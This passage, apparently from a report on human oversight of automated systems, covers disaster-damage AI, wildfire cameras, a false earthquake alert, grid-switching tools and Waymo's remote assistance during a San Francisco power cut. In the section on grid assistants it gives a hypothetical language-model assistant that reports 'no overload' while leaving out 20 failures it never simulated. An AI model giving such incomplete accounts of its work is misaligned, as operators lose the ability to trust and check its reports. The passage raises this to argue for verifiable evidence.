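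This requirement conflicts with the plan to move the model into the field. Manzini and Gottron report in *AI Decision Support for Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* that CLARKE can now run on an ordinary laptop without a connection, so crews don't have to wait for an upload. But few drone crews include a machine-learning specialist who could recognise a problem like the one at Dekle Beach. A crew could send a remote specialist the labels with a small cropped photograph of each building, which would take far less bandwidth than sending the full map. The software could also measure the resolution of images and refuse those that are too coarse.

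Texas A&M Stories' *Texas A&M disaster-response AI gains national recognition, expanded use among emergency responders* (2026) reports that 125 responders from 63 agencies had trained on CLARKE by November. It quotes Manzini as saying that the system provides assessments in minutes instead of 18 to 24 hours. That comparison holds once the images have reached the computer. McNabb's *FlyGuys and TerraFort Cut Disaster Damage Assessments from Months to Days* (2026) covers a longer process in a commercial deployment that year. The two companies announced that they had cut damage assessment after Super Typhoon Sinlaku from months to ten days.

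Other drones used in 2026 did physical work. US federal agencies used them to light controlled burns, as well as to map wildfires and find hotspots, according to Hossain's *Drones Are Already on the Front Lines of Wildfire Response* (2026). After a flood in August, Nepal tested a drone that could carry 220 pounds and asked other countries for more, while China had 47 drones flying, according to DroneXL's *Nepal Asks Abroad For Cargo Drones As China Flies 47 Next Door* (2026).

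### Checking for smoke before sending fire engines

Reviewers are better able to check wildfire camera alerts than damage maps. California's ALERTCalifornia network has more than 1,200 cameras, each scanning its surroundings every two minutes. When the software detects possible smoke, it alerts a dispatch centre, where staff decide whether the image shows a fire. They can compare it with images from other cameras, data from heat-detecting satellites and reports from people on the ground, according to KESQ's *How firefighters are leveraging artificial intelligence technology to detect wildfires*. A second camera shows the plume from another angle, giving the reviewer evidence that the first alert did not use.

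The reviewers are needed because dust and clouds can look like smoke. Developers also had to train the software to ignore steam from geothermal fields. Staff corrections help train it too, according to KION's *How California is using AI to snuff out wildfires before they explode*.

A short check takes little time compared with the time the cameras can save. *Eyes in the Sky* (Tracy, 2025) describes a fire near Fresno that a camera spotted 20 minutes before the first emergency call. *Over 1,000 AI cameras help spot Calif. wildfires* (Rogers) describes an alert near Auburn that came at 2:33 one morning, when nobody had called. Staff confirmed it and sent engines, and crews put the fire out within an area 30 feet square.

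Of the 7,553 wildfires in the state fire agency's area in 2024, the cameras detected 1,668 (22%), including 636 (8% of all the fires) before anyone called. These figures exclude false alarms, so they do not measure the reviewers' workload or performance. The cameras missed most fires or detected them only after someone had called, partly because they cannot see into canyons or through mountains. Phone calls are a backup for finding missed fires, whereas the roads labelled "clear" had no backup. Calls are least reliable in remote places at night, where the cameras are most useful.

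Rogers says people verify alerts before engines go out, but a chief at the agency told Tracy that his staff trust the system enough to start the process of sending resources as soon as a detection arrives. Both accounts could be true if staff prepare a crew while they check the alert. If engines left before the check was finished, the check would change from a gate into a switch, in Baum and Laux's terms. That could be worthwhile because a dispatcher can call an engine back, but not if a second fire starts while the engine is away.

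### An earthquake alert that nobody approved

On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert, the early-warning system of the US Geological Survey (USGS), sent phones in California and Nevada an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. The alert reached some people in the San Francisco Bay Area, nearly 200 miles away (Fang, 2025, *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada*). FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* reports that the alert was automatic and that scientists removed it afterwards. The cancellation took several minutes.

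USGS (2026) traced the error to five seismometers. Three gave false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the processing centres, a fourth had malfunctioned, and a fifth had picked up local noise. Software safeguards against false signals failed to stop the alert. Because the first three stations shared a fault, their agreement was not independent confirmation, just as a second reviewer's agreement is not when both reviewers rely on the same outdated record.

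A seismologist might have known about the fault or wondered why neighbouring stations were quiet. False alerts also do harm. The Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025) said in a letter to the agency that this one had confused emergency managers as well as the public. People who receive several false alerts may ignore a real one. These are serious reasons to want a human to approve each alert.

Waiting for a person to approve an earthquake alert would enlarge the area that receives no warning. When a real magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck the same area in December 2024, ShakeAlert (2024) issued its first message 16.3 seconds after the earthquake began. The most damaging waves travel at roughly 3.5 km per second, so they had already gone about 57 km. If approval had taken another ten seconds, the waves would have gone about 92 km, and the area without warning, which includes the places with the strongest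 shaking, would have been 2.6 times as large.

Ten seconds is also very little time for a useful check. The person would have to be alert at any hour for a rare event, and would see mostly the same readings as the software. Someone who feared delaying a real warning would have good reason to approve everything. Sending the alert is also the safer choice, since a false alert usually makes people take cover for nothing, while a late one can leave them under falling masonry.

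A human check is easier to justify far from the earthquake. The waves would have taken about 90 seconds to reach the Bay Area, so a delay to check the alert would still have left more than a minute of warning. But a magnitude 5.9 earthquake is unlikely to do much damage at that distance, and the agency could avoid most of the confusion by limiting how far it sends such alerts. In the letter, Mullin also asked about the criteria for sending them.

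An automatic alert is the better choice for people near the earthquake. Seismologists can still keep control beforehand by taking faulty stations out of service and requiring confirmation from stations that do not share a communications link. They can also cancel a false alert faster. In December 2025 the software sent the warning without good enough evidence, and a quick human approval would probably not have supplied better evidence.

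## Decision tools, automatic control and inspection robots in energy

Many decisions about a power grid can wait for hours, unlike an earthquake alert, which has to go out before anyone can check it. Operators can compare plans in the evening, test them in a simulator and carry out the chosen one the next morning. They also have live measurements of the power flows that their software predicts. A control room should therefore be one of the better places for a person to catch a machine's errors.

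### Congestion in the control room

TenneT, the Dutch transmission system operator, runs the country's high-voltage grid. Its control-room staff must keep the power on every line and transformer within its limit. Congestion means that the flow is close to or above a limit. An overload can spread from line to line, as happened in the North American blackout of 2003.

*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis, describes two half-shifts in one of TenneT's control rooms, with eight operators at work and a handover between crews. Formal interviews were impossible, so Koster questioned four of the operators between tasks. Regular operators each look after a region and coordinate its maintenance, while a senior operator in the middle of the room deals with congestion. Each operator has six screens and a view of a shared wall of maps and charts. When a load rises, operators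 guess at the cause and look for evidence in another program, such as the weather radar or the price forecast. If prices are about to fall so low that producers will cut their output anyway, the operators may wait.

Under a rule called N-1, operators plan for the failure of any one component. Two identical parallel lines, for example, should together carry no more than one could carry alone, which leaves half of their capacity unused. Operators sometimes let the load reach 120% of this limit for a while. Each line then carries 60% of its physical capacity, and the operators accept that the failure of one line would overload the other.

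The cheapest way to relieve congestion is to re-route power by switching connections. Operators can also pay producers to change their output (redispatch), but this requires lengthy communication. In an emergency, they can isolate part of the network, which relieves the overload but leaves fewer backup routes.

Solar and wind power have made grid operators' work harder. In *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support*, Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster describe more frequent congestion and narrower safety margins. In one part of the Dutch grid, cheap land has attracted solar parks, which create power flows that are new to the operators. Maintenance regularly has to wait because the equipment must stay in service. Yet *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020) reported that operators mostly searched for remedies by hand, then tested them in a simulator.

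### Re-routing power with a switch

Engineers call a change of connections a topological action. It works because electricity divides among parallel paths, and more of it takes the path with lower impedance (roughly, less opposition to the flow).

Suppose two solar farms, A and B, each feed 60 MW into a substation, and two lines run from there to a city. Each line can carry 70 MW, but line 2 has twice the impedance of line 1, so line 1 takes two-thirds of the power, or 80 MW. The farms and lines connect to two metal bars called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins the bars. If the operator opens the coupler with farm A and line 1 on one busbar and farm B and line 2 on the other, each line carries only the 60 MW from its own farm.

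| | Coupler closed | Coupler open |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | 80 MW (114% of its limit) | 60 MW (86%) |
| Line 2 | 40 MW (57%) | 60 MW (86%) |
| If line 1 fails | Line 2 must carry 120 MW (171%) | Farm A loses its connection; line 2 stays at 60 MW |

Without the switch, the operator would have to cut the farms' total output from 120 to 105 MW and compensate their owners for the difference. But opening the coupler leaves farm A dependent on a single line. TenneT's GridOptions tool would reject this split because it requires at least two lines or transformers on each busbar and rules out any arrangement in which one failure cuts off part of the network.

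Real grids are difficult because they can be arranged in so many ways. If each of nine substations had one normal arrangement and four split ones, there would be 5^9, or nearly two million, combinations. Allowing splits at no more than three substations at once would reduce this to 5,989, few enough for a computer to search but still too many for an operator.

### How GridOptions builds its plans

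The first version of GridOptions covers nine substations in the Dutch 110 kV grid and has the same limit of three open couplers. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, designed it for the safety analysis that operators carry out each evening for the following day, when they can wait about an hour for an answer. It starts from TenneT's grid model and its forecasts of production and consumption, and then works in five steps:

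1. A fast approximation estimates the flows for every allowed arrangement at each time of day, both with everything working and with each single failure.
2. A filter keeps the arrangements that stay within limits for longest, and makes sure that some are available at every time of day.
3. A route-finding algorithm joins these arrangements into schedules for the whole day. It looks for low loads, few open couplers and little switching.
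4. The software groups schedules that change the same substations and keeps the best few from each group, usually 20 to 30 in all.
5. The simulator that operators already use recalculates the flows in full for these schedules.

The third step has to trade one aim against another, such as a lower peak load against fewer switches. Suppose one schedule keeps the same arrangement all day and peaks at 98% load, while another switches twice and peaks at 85%. If each switch counts as five points of load, the second schedule scores 95 and the first 98, so the second is better because lower scores are better. If each switch counts as ten points, the second scores 105 and the first is better. The tool tries many random weights, so both schedules can reach the operator.

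The operator sees a table with the highest load at each hour, the number of substations to switch and the number of open couplers, with high loads marked in yellow and red. From there the operator can open the detailed flows and a drawing of each substation. Relatively simple plans often cut the load on congested lines by 10% to 20%, and in one example switching two substations relieved congestion in several hours. These are early results from the developers, who left a larger analysis of congested days to a later article.

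### What operators accept

Operators prefer to leave every coupler closed if the forecast allows it, and GridOptions shows them that option first. A new set of plans every evening would have overloaded them, because they need to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it on the real grid. The full search could also take too long. TenneT therefore deployed a fixed shortlist of plans, which the tool tests against each day's forecast. The developers run the search separately on past days and update the list perhaps once a month, after reviewing the new plans with the operators.

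This moves the hardest part of the check to a time when nobody is in a hurry. In the evening, the operator only has to judge whether a familiar plan suits the next day, much as an AtomicOrchid coordinator could safely take two seconds to approve an assignment he had already considered. However, an unusual day may need a plan that is not on the list.

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with all eight of its users, the senior operators. All of them completed 11 small tasks, four without any help. Three also rated the tool's usability, at 92 out of 100, but the researchers had picked two of them for doing so well on the tasks. In a questionnaire, the eight operators reported little familiarity with AI and were neutral about relying on it, though they thought it could help them. Their overall trust score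 was 69 out of 100.

The researchers acknowledge that none of the tasks contained a poor recommendation. The study therefore shows that operators can use the tool, but not that they would notice if it was wrong. Recordings showed that they sometimes skipped the substation drawing because they already knew which switches a plan would change. This saves time with a fixed list, but they could miss a mistake that appeared only in the drawing. Neither this study nor the description of the tool reports how often operators adopted or rejected its plans.

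### A power plant that the forecast missed

During Koster's visit, the load on one branch of the grid rose to 110%. The senior operator decided to keep watching and prepare a backup plan. He opened the forecast, which showed no congestion there. At 120%, he knew from the alarms that he had to act. He tried two switching plans in the control system's simulator, but neither was good enough, and redispatch would have been too slow. He tested a plan to isolate a section of the network, then ordered it. This was a "quick and dirty" fix that left less backup. He also arranged for two producers to reduce their output. Afterwards he found that the cause was a facility producing 70 MW despite a declared output of zero.

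GridOptions relies on the same forecasting system, so its plans for that day would have left out the 70 MW too, and checking them against the forecast would not have revealed the error. The operator noticed it because he had measurements that did not depend on the producer's declaration, but he had to search through several programs to find the mismatch. Koster suggests that software could compare forecasts with measurements continuously. That might help operators catch errors more than a longer list of plans would.

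The operators told Koster that they needed more and better data. Forecasts arrived only every one to three hours, were often incomplete and gave no reason for the predicted problems. GridOptions is also one more program for operators to check. The three operators who rated its usability gave it high marks on everything except integration, which they scored 3 or 4 out of 5.

A crew that chooses a plan in the evening may leave the next shift to carry it out, so the handover has to include the reason for the plan and the conditions for abandoning it. Koster designed a screen that would follow a plan through successive forecasts, show when the plan was becoming less effective, and let operators request new searches. Staff shortages kept operators from evaluating the screen, so a control-room researcher and the tool's lead engineer did. The engineer thought the search should ideally run automatically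 once someone had set its limits.

### What holds topology tools back elsewhere

TenneT's problems are common. *Network Topology Optimisation*, a 2025 review by Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, drew on interviews with six vendors and nine transmission operators. It found topology optimisation tools partly in use at 13 operators, mostly for planning, but none fully integrated with an operator's other systems. One tool in North America had saved $100 million in congestion costs. British operators already switch one or occasionally two connections by hand, and NESO estimates that considering two or three at a time could save up to £75 million more a year.

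Slow calculation is one obstacle. On a network the size of Britain's, the full calculation takes 18 times as long as the usual approximation, which ignores voltage problems. The approximation is typically within 1% to 2% of the full result, but its error can reach about 25%. Many tools, including GridOptions, therefore search with the approximation and use the full calculation only on the plans that remain. This final check can expose bad plans, but the operator never sees any good ones that the search wrongly discarded.

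Most interfaces are also too poor for a busy control room, so a support team usually runs the software and advises the operators. The team has more time to check the results, but the operator who makes the decision gets them second-hand.

The network models are a harder problem. Vendors often maintain their own copy of the grid model, separate from the control system's. If a line is out for repair but the copy still shows it in service, the tool may recommend sending power through it. The operator can catch this by testing the plan on the live model. NESO wants the models aligned, which would prevent many such mistakes, but an error in a single shared model would affect both the tool's recommendation and the operator's test. Live measurements would then matter even more as an independent check.

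Operators may also want to accept just part of a plan, but NESO warns that carrying out only some of the actions in an optimal set may bring none of the calculated benefit. *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids* (Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a prototype in which a person can lock in, change or forbid an action and then have the software recalculate the rest. The paper lists constraints that optimisation software cannot easily include, such as wear on switches, staff availability, switching order and the procedure for restoring the grid after a blackout.

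In a worked example covering 12 hours on a test grid modelled on Germany's, the software's best schedule needed 76 switching actions. Editing the schedule with the prototype reduced this to 10 and made the result only 0.2% worse. The edited schedule included an arrangement that the software had not considered. This is only one example, and software that penalised switching, as GridOptions does, might have found a similar schedule by itself. Local knowledge, such as the fact that the only qualified technician is at another substation, would be harder to build into the software.

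### Why Swissgrid could automate

Swissgrid, which runs Switzerland's high-voltage grid, has automated a different task, balancing production and consumption to keep the grid's frequency at 50 hertz. When the two drift apart, it activates control energy, meaning that providers raise or lower their output or consumption at short notice.

Swissgrid's Optimizer at first only gave recommendations, and operators hardly used it. In *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, the company's own account, Steiner says they had done the job for decades and asked "why should a machine suddenly be able to do it better?" The tool also took a lot of time to use, so Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to increase its use. Between January and May 2025, the company turned it into an autopilot. Swissgrid (2026) says the Optimizer now works out how much control energy the grid needs, selects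 the cheapest offers and activates them, while operators regularly check the results.

Automation removed the effort that had discouraged operators, but it also removed the step where they could refuse a recommendation. The project team had aimed for the highest possible usage, but usage is not evidence that the recommendations were right. Steiner gives no figures for errors, savings or operator interventions.

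Even so, control energy is a better candidate for automation than congestion, partly because it requires faster decisions. Imbalances arise throughout the day, and operators were often too busy to analyse the data in time. Delaying a day-ahead switching plan for approval does almost no harm, although an overload like the one Koster watched cannot wait.

The Optimizer's mistakes are also easier to undo than switching mistakes. If it activates too much control energy, it can correct this a little later, and the error mainly costs money unless it is large. An operator can also close a coupler again, but even routine switching requires coordination with people on site for their safety, and some switches do not work remotely.

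The possible harm from activating control energy is also easier to limit. Each offer covers a certain amount of power, and a company can cap the total that software may activate, whereas opening one coupler can redirect power across a whole region. Designers can sometimes build such limits into the controls. *Human-on-the-loop Distributed Control of Grid-Interactive Buildings for Demand Response Participation* (Mazarei Saadabadi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for a group of buildings that reduce their electricity use together. A manager chooses the reduction, and the controls restrict how far and how fast power can change. The paper proves that power and indoor temperatures stay within set limits if the measurements are exact and the weather stays within a given range, but the system was tested only in simulation.

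Perhaps the most important difference is how soon a mistake becomes visible. Operators can see within minutes whether an imbalance is shrinking, so a few months of operation produce a lot of evidence about the Optimizer. But a bad switching plan may work perfectly all day because its weakness appears only if a particular component fails, so months without trouble are weak evidence that the plans were safe.

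These are differences of degree, and it may be possible to automate some switching. According to NESO, the most automated product it examined offers "automated execution" of 95% of switching actions, chosen from especially robust sets under rules that operators define. NESO also concludes that today's tools are still used only in tests or for limited control-room support. Regular checks of the Optimizer's past decisions come too late to stop a bad activation, but they can reveal a recurring fault if staff can still recognise a good decision.

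### Inspection robots and the engineers beside them

Energy companies also use robots to inspect wind farms, substations and nuclear sites, but the person in the loop can cost more than the robot saves. Mitchell (2024) writes in *Symbiotic multi-robot fleets for scalable resilient cyber physical systems* that companies typically test single robots on short jobs in controlled conditions, each with a team of engineers, and that this does not make large sites more productive.

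If a technician inspects a substation in four hours, and a robot takes the same time with three engineers beside it, the robot inspection uses twelve hours of labour instead of four. To break even on labour, the same engineers would have to run three such inspections at once, which works only if the robots rarely need help at the same time. The robot may still be worthwhile if it lets everyone, including the engineers, stay out of a radioactive area.

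Mitchell proposes mixed fleets of robots that help one another solve problems and report to a human supervisor. The software can connect up to 1,800 robots, sensors and other pieces of equipment in near real time. That figure reflects how much data the system can handle. A supervisor could attend to only a tiny fraction of that equipment, so the saving depends on how many problems the robots can solve without human help.

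### Language-model assistants for grid analysis

Researchers are also connecting language models to power-grid simulators. Such an assistant can take a question in ordinary words, run a calculation and use the result to decide what to run next. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, survey these systems in power grids and three other fields. They find a gap between what benchmarks test and what live operation requires. In all four fields, developers lack standard tests of trustworthiness, adequate arrangements for human oversight, and safety guarantees for unfamiliar conditions and attacks. An early mistake can also carry through all the later steps.

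For example, an operator might ask whether a crew can take a line out of service tomorrow. The assistant simulates 380 of the 400 possible single failures and replies that it found no overload. The reply is true, but the operator also needs to know about the 20 it did not simulate. A benchmark that scored only the final answer would mark the reply correct whenever those 20 were harmless.

Al-Refai and colleagues distinguish explanations that only justify an answer from those that give people evidence they can test. In this example, that evidence would be a list of the failures simulated, with the date and version of the grid data. The operator could then see that 20 failures were missing and run them in the control room's own simulator.

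## Remote assistance for driverless cars

In remote assistance, a distant worker answers a driverless car's questions while the car keeps driving itself. The worker usually sees the road only when the car sends a question, whereas a grid operator can check a plan whenever something looks wrong. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compares the worker to a dispatcher who gives a human driver information or advice. Aurora made the comparison in a reply to Senator Edward Markey, who had asked seven American companies in February 2026 how they use these workers.

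### From the question to the answer

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, carries paying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. Its reply to Markey describes roughly these steps:

1. The car meets a scene that its software cannot interpret with confidence, such as an unusual road closure. It slows, stops or carries on, depending on the scene.
2. It sends a question with video from its cameras, and software assigns the question to a free worker who has passed a test for that kind of request.
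3. The worker looks at the scene and answers, or suggests a path around an obstacle.
4. The car compares the answer with what its sensors now detect, and then follows, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car waited for a cyclist to pass before it took the suggested path.
5. The worker returns to a common pool and takes the next question, which may come from a car in another city.

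Waymo says the exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car usually resolves its question before the worker answers.

In remote driving, a distant person steers and brakes, so video delay is dangerous. At 25 mph, a car travels about nine feet in a quarter of a second. A safety driver sits in the car and watches the road, as one was supposed to do in the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The takeover times that researchers measure in simulators apply to safety drivers. Waymo's remote workers do not watch the cars between requests for help, so they can't catch an error that the software doesn't detect as a possible problem, such as mistaking a closed freeway lane for an open one.

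All seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would refuse unsafe advice from a remote worker. But *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that relied on a worker's wrong information and passed a school bus with its stop sign out. A car can reject a path that would hit a cyclist if it detects the cyclist, but it has much less information for judging advice when it requested help because it could not interpret the scene.

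### What the companies disclose

The companies' letters, and their later answers to Markey's staff, give the workers different powers and report different transmission delays.

| Company | What a remote worker can do | One-way delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not given |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | 100–140; 500 at worst |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | 300 from the car, 80 back |
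| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path and, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | 333 at worst |

About half of Waymo's remote assistance workers are in the Philippines. Markey's office objects to the longer communication delay and to these workers' lack of US driving licences. The delay is a tenth of a second longer, which matters little when a worker needs several seconds to look and answer. Unfamiliarity with American roads could matter more, although Waymo says it trains these workers in local road rules.

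Tesla's workers can take control remotely only when the car is nearly stationary. Moving the car this way could clear a blocked street before anyone arrives in person. Aurora argues against such a feature on the grounds that if its own staff cannot steer a truck remotely, a hacker cannot either. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training.

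None of the seven companies would publish how often its vehicles need help. Motional gave partial data, reporting that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. The software now handles most of the routine obstacles, so the remaining requests for help are probably more varied, much as Bainbridge predicted for industrial plants.

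### Forty-three cars per worker

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote-assistance workers on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per worker. Researchers recommend five for remote supervisors who, unlike Waymo's workers, watch their vehicles. The figure of 43 is rough because some cars are always parked or charging and the 70 workers include a US team that deals with collisions and the police.

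Under the fan-out formula, one worker can serve 43 cars if each car runs without help for 42 times as long as a request takes. If a request takes 30 seconds (an invented figure), each car has to run for 21 minutes between requests. To keep workers busy no more than 70% of the time, each car would have to go about half an hour between requests.

The figures also put an upper limit on how much help the cars can be getting. Seventy workers on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo provided more than 400,000 rides a week. Each ride could have used at most about 106 seconds of a worker's time on average, over about ten miles. People are clearly not driving these cars remotely. But a car that needs only one answer per ride still depends on getting it, and a weekly average doesn't show how long the car waits.

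The fleet has since grown to 4,488 cars in November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. That would be 64 per worker if Waymo had not added staff. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo completed about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September. The company told Markey that its cars request help less and less often per mile, so on an ordinary day staffing can reasonably grow more slowly than the fleet.

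### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity (Bloomberg Government, *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage*, 2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The following timeline combines Waymo's account to the state regulator (Waymo, 2026) with the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

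| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals go dark; Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car to let other crews in |
| 3 p.m. | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own sites have lost power |
| 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
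| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to move a car that is blocking a fire crew; ten minutes later, one is still on hold |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transport authority, SFCTA, both describe more than 1,500 stalled cars, but that is the number of stops. Some of the stops had ordinary causes such as heavy traffic. More than 96% of the 1,593 stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and Waymo told KQED that its own staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars.

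The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Most of these crossings involved no long stop, even if every long stop happened at a dark signal. The software could generally handle these junctions, and the delay came from asking people to confirm what it planned to do.

Waymo stresses in its letter to Markey that its cars drive safely without a worker and usually resolve their own questions. But at the dark signals, a car that had asked for confirmation waited for an answer. That made the worker a gate, in Baum and Laux's terms, so a shortage of workers stopped the cars. Without human help, the cars could avoid a collision but could not always clear the junction.

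### Requests that arrive together

If 800 cars each send one question in the same minute, and all 70 workers do nothing but answer them at 30 seconds each, the last car waits 5.7 minutes (800 × 30 seconds / 70). If the same 800 questions arrive evenly over half an hour, they take up less than a fifth of the workers' time, and hardly any car waits. A ratio based on the average is the same in both cases.

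The real surge was probably harder to clear than this example. A route through a dark district crosses many signals, so a car that gets an answer may need another a few blocks later. Suspending rides does not end the requests, because the cars must still cross dark junctions to park. This may be one reason reports to the city peaked after 5:55.

The cars also blocked one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that workers may have to free particular cars before others can move, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately. A worker who helps one car and then returns to the pool of available staff may never see the whole jam.

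To answer all 800 questions within a minute, Waymo would need 400 workers. According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule. Under the earlier rule, 3,000 cars would have about 1,000 operators, which is more than enough for this surge, but most of them would have almost nothing to do on an ordinary day.

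Reducing the number of questions is cheaper. With 90% fewer questions, the 70 workers could answer the remaining 80 in about a minute. Waymo took this approach after the power cut. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and should reduce the number of questions they send. An internal alert also warns staff when questions about dark signals suddenly increase. An early warning could have helped a great deal on 20 December, when nearly an hour passed between the surge and the suspension of service.

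Marking a region replaces hundreds of separate approvals with one human decision made in advance. If the software misjudges a certain kind of dark junction, though, many cars may now make the same mistake without a worker checking any of them. Marking regions is probably still worthwhile where the software is reliable, but the 7,000 crossings are evidence mainly about San Francisco's junctions under the old rules, when workers still answered some of the questions.

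Another remedy, used by Zoox, is to monitor how busy its remote workers are and put fewer robotaxis on the road when they are stretched. This limits demand whatever the cause, whereas a blackout marker helps only in a blackout. Remote workers cannot get a car moving once its battery is empty. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026) reports that several Waymo cars ran out of battery in San Francisco's traffic on 4 July 2026 and had to be towed.

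### Firefighters and dispatchers who never chose the system

Grid operators at TenneT helped to shape the tool they use, but firefighters, ambulance crews and bus drivers had no such role with the driverless cars they have to work around. The California Public Utilities Commission (2023) asked Waymo and its competitor Cruise how often their cars had stopped unexpectedly and obstructed emergency crews, and why remote operators did not simply take control.

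According to SFMTA, when a driverless car is in the way, San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's external microphone and loudspeaker and ask it to move the car remotely. If the company can't, it can release control to the firefighters, who move the car themselves. Each of these steps takes a firefighter away from the fire. Dispatchers can also call a hotline or message companies to keep their cars out of the area.

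On the day of the power cut, the city's emergency dispatchers received about 40% more calls than usual. They also made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stopped Waymo car blocked public transport, in one case for 41 minutes. These numbers are probably too low, since staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. Waymo knows of two cars that emergency crews moved by hand, while the city's records show at least four.

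When many cars stop at once, public employees do part of the work that Waymo saves on a normal day. This work is not included in the ratio of 43 cars per worker. At a city hearing in March 2026, officials complained that their crews had become "default roadside assistance", and Waymo's representatives agreed that emergency workers should not have to do this.

The hotline should be easier to fix than the questions from the cars. City dispatchers called it about once every ten minutes between 3 and 8 p.m., which a few dedicated people could handle even if others were using the line too. Since July 2026, California law has required companies to connect emergency workers to a human within 30 seconds. But the ambulance crew needed someone who could move the car, and a quick answer doesn't guarantee that. A limit on the time taken to clear the road would address this need more directly, although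 companies could not always meet it in a traffic jam.

Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars. At the hearing, it said it had improved staffing for major incidents, but gave no figures. The fire and emergency departments wanted their messages to go directly to the cars' software, so that the cars would stay away from emergencies. Waymo would not commit to this at the hearing. A direct link would matter most in a surge, because it would work even if nobody was free at either end. During the power cut, dispatchers sent two such messages about one fire, but a Waymo car still blocked a crew on its way there.

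Driverless cars have also responded unreliably to hand signals. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its software after a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would normally remember that the officer was there. Waymo had completed an update by 6 November.

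San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, joint exercises, and data on where and for how long cars stop. Waymo voluntarily disclosed its total number of stops but treats the details as confidential. Without those details, the city cannot tell whether cars tend to block the same fire station or evacuation route. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, whose research added waiting time to the fan-out formula, sees the power cut as a reason to regulate remote assistance itself. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. After the breakdown on 4 July, San Francisco's mayor asked for tighter state rules, and a congressman proposed a federal law on hotlines and training.

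### Crash rates

Waymo told Markey in a letter that, over their first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars were in 90% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Its figure for San Francisco is 88%, and Rivers cites a newer overall figure of 95%.

Waymo's recent failures seem small compared with that difference. Its cars entered closed freeway lanes in eleven incidents between 1 October and 9 November 2026, without a collision or injury. California still banned them from its freeways, calling the incursions an "imminent hazard" to the public because people were working in some of the closed lanes. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. Federal regulators are also examining why its cars kept passing stopped school buses after a software update meant to prevent this. They are separately investigating a January collision in which one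 of its cars struck a child near a school.

These investigations are compatible with the low crash rate. Each violation puts children at risk, but a car that illegally passes a school bus usually hits nobody, so hundreds of violations could leave the rate unchanged. Crash statistics also don't include a patient's 40-minute wait for an ambulance. Even so, the cars have probably prevented many more serious injuries than these incidents caused, and withdrawing them because of the power cut would be hard to justify on safety grounds.

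The crash rate is much less useful for judging the risk during a major earthquake, which could cut power and phone service across San Francisco at once. The cars are supposed to pull over if they lose contact with the remote workers. Hundreds of parked cars might do little harm on wide streets, but even a few could block fire engines on a narrow evacuation route, and nobody could reach the company to have them moved.

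## AI-assisted targeting in war

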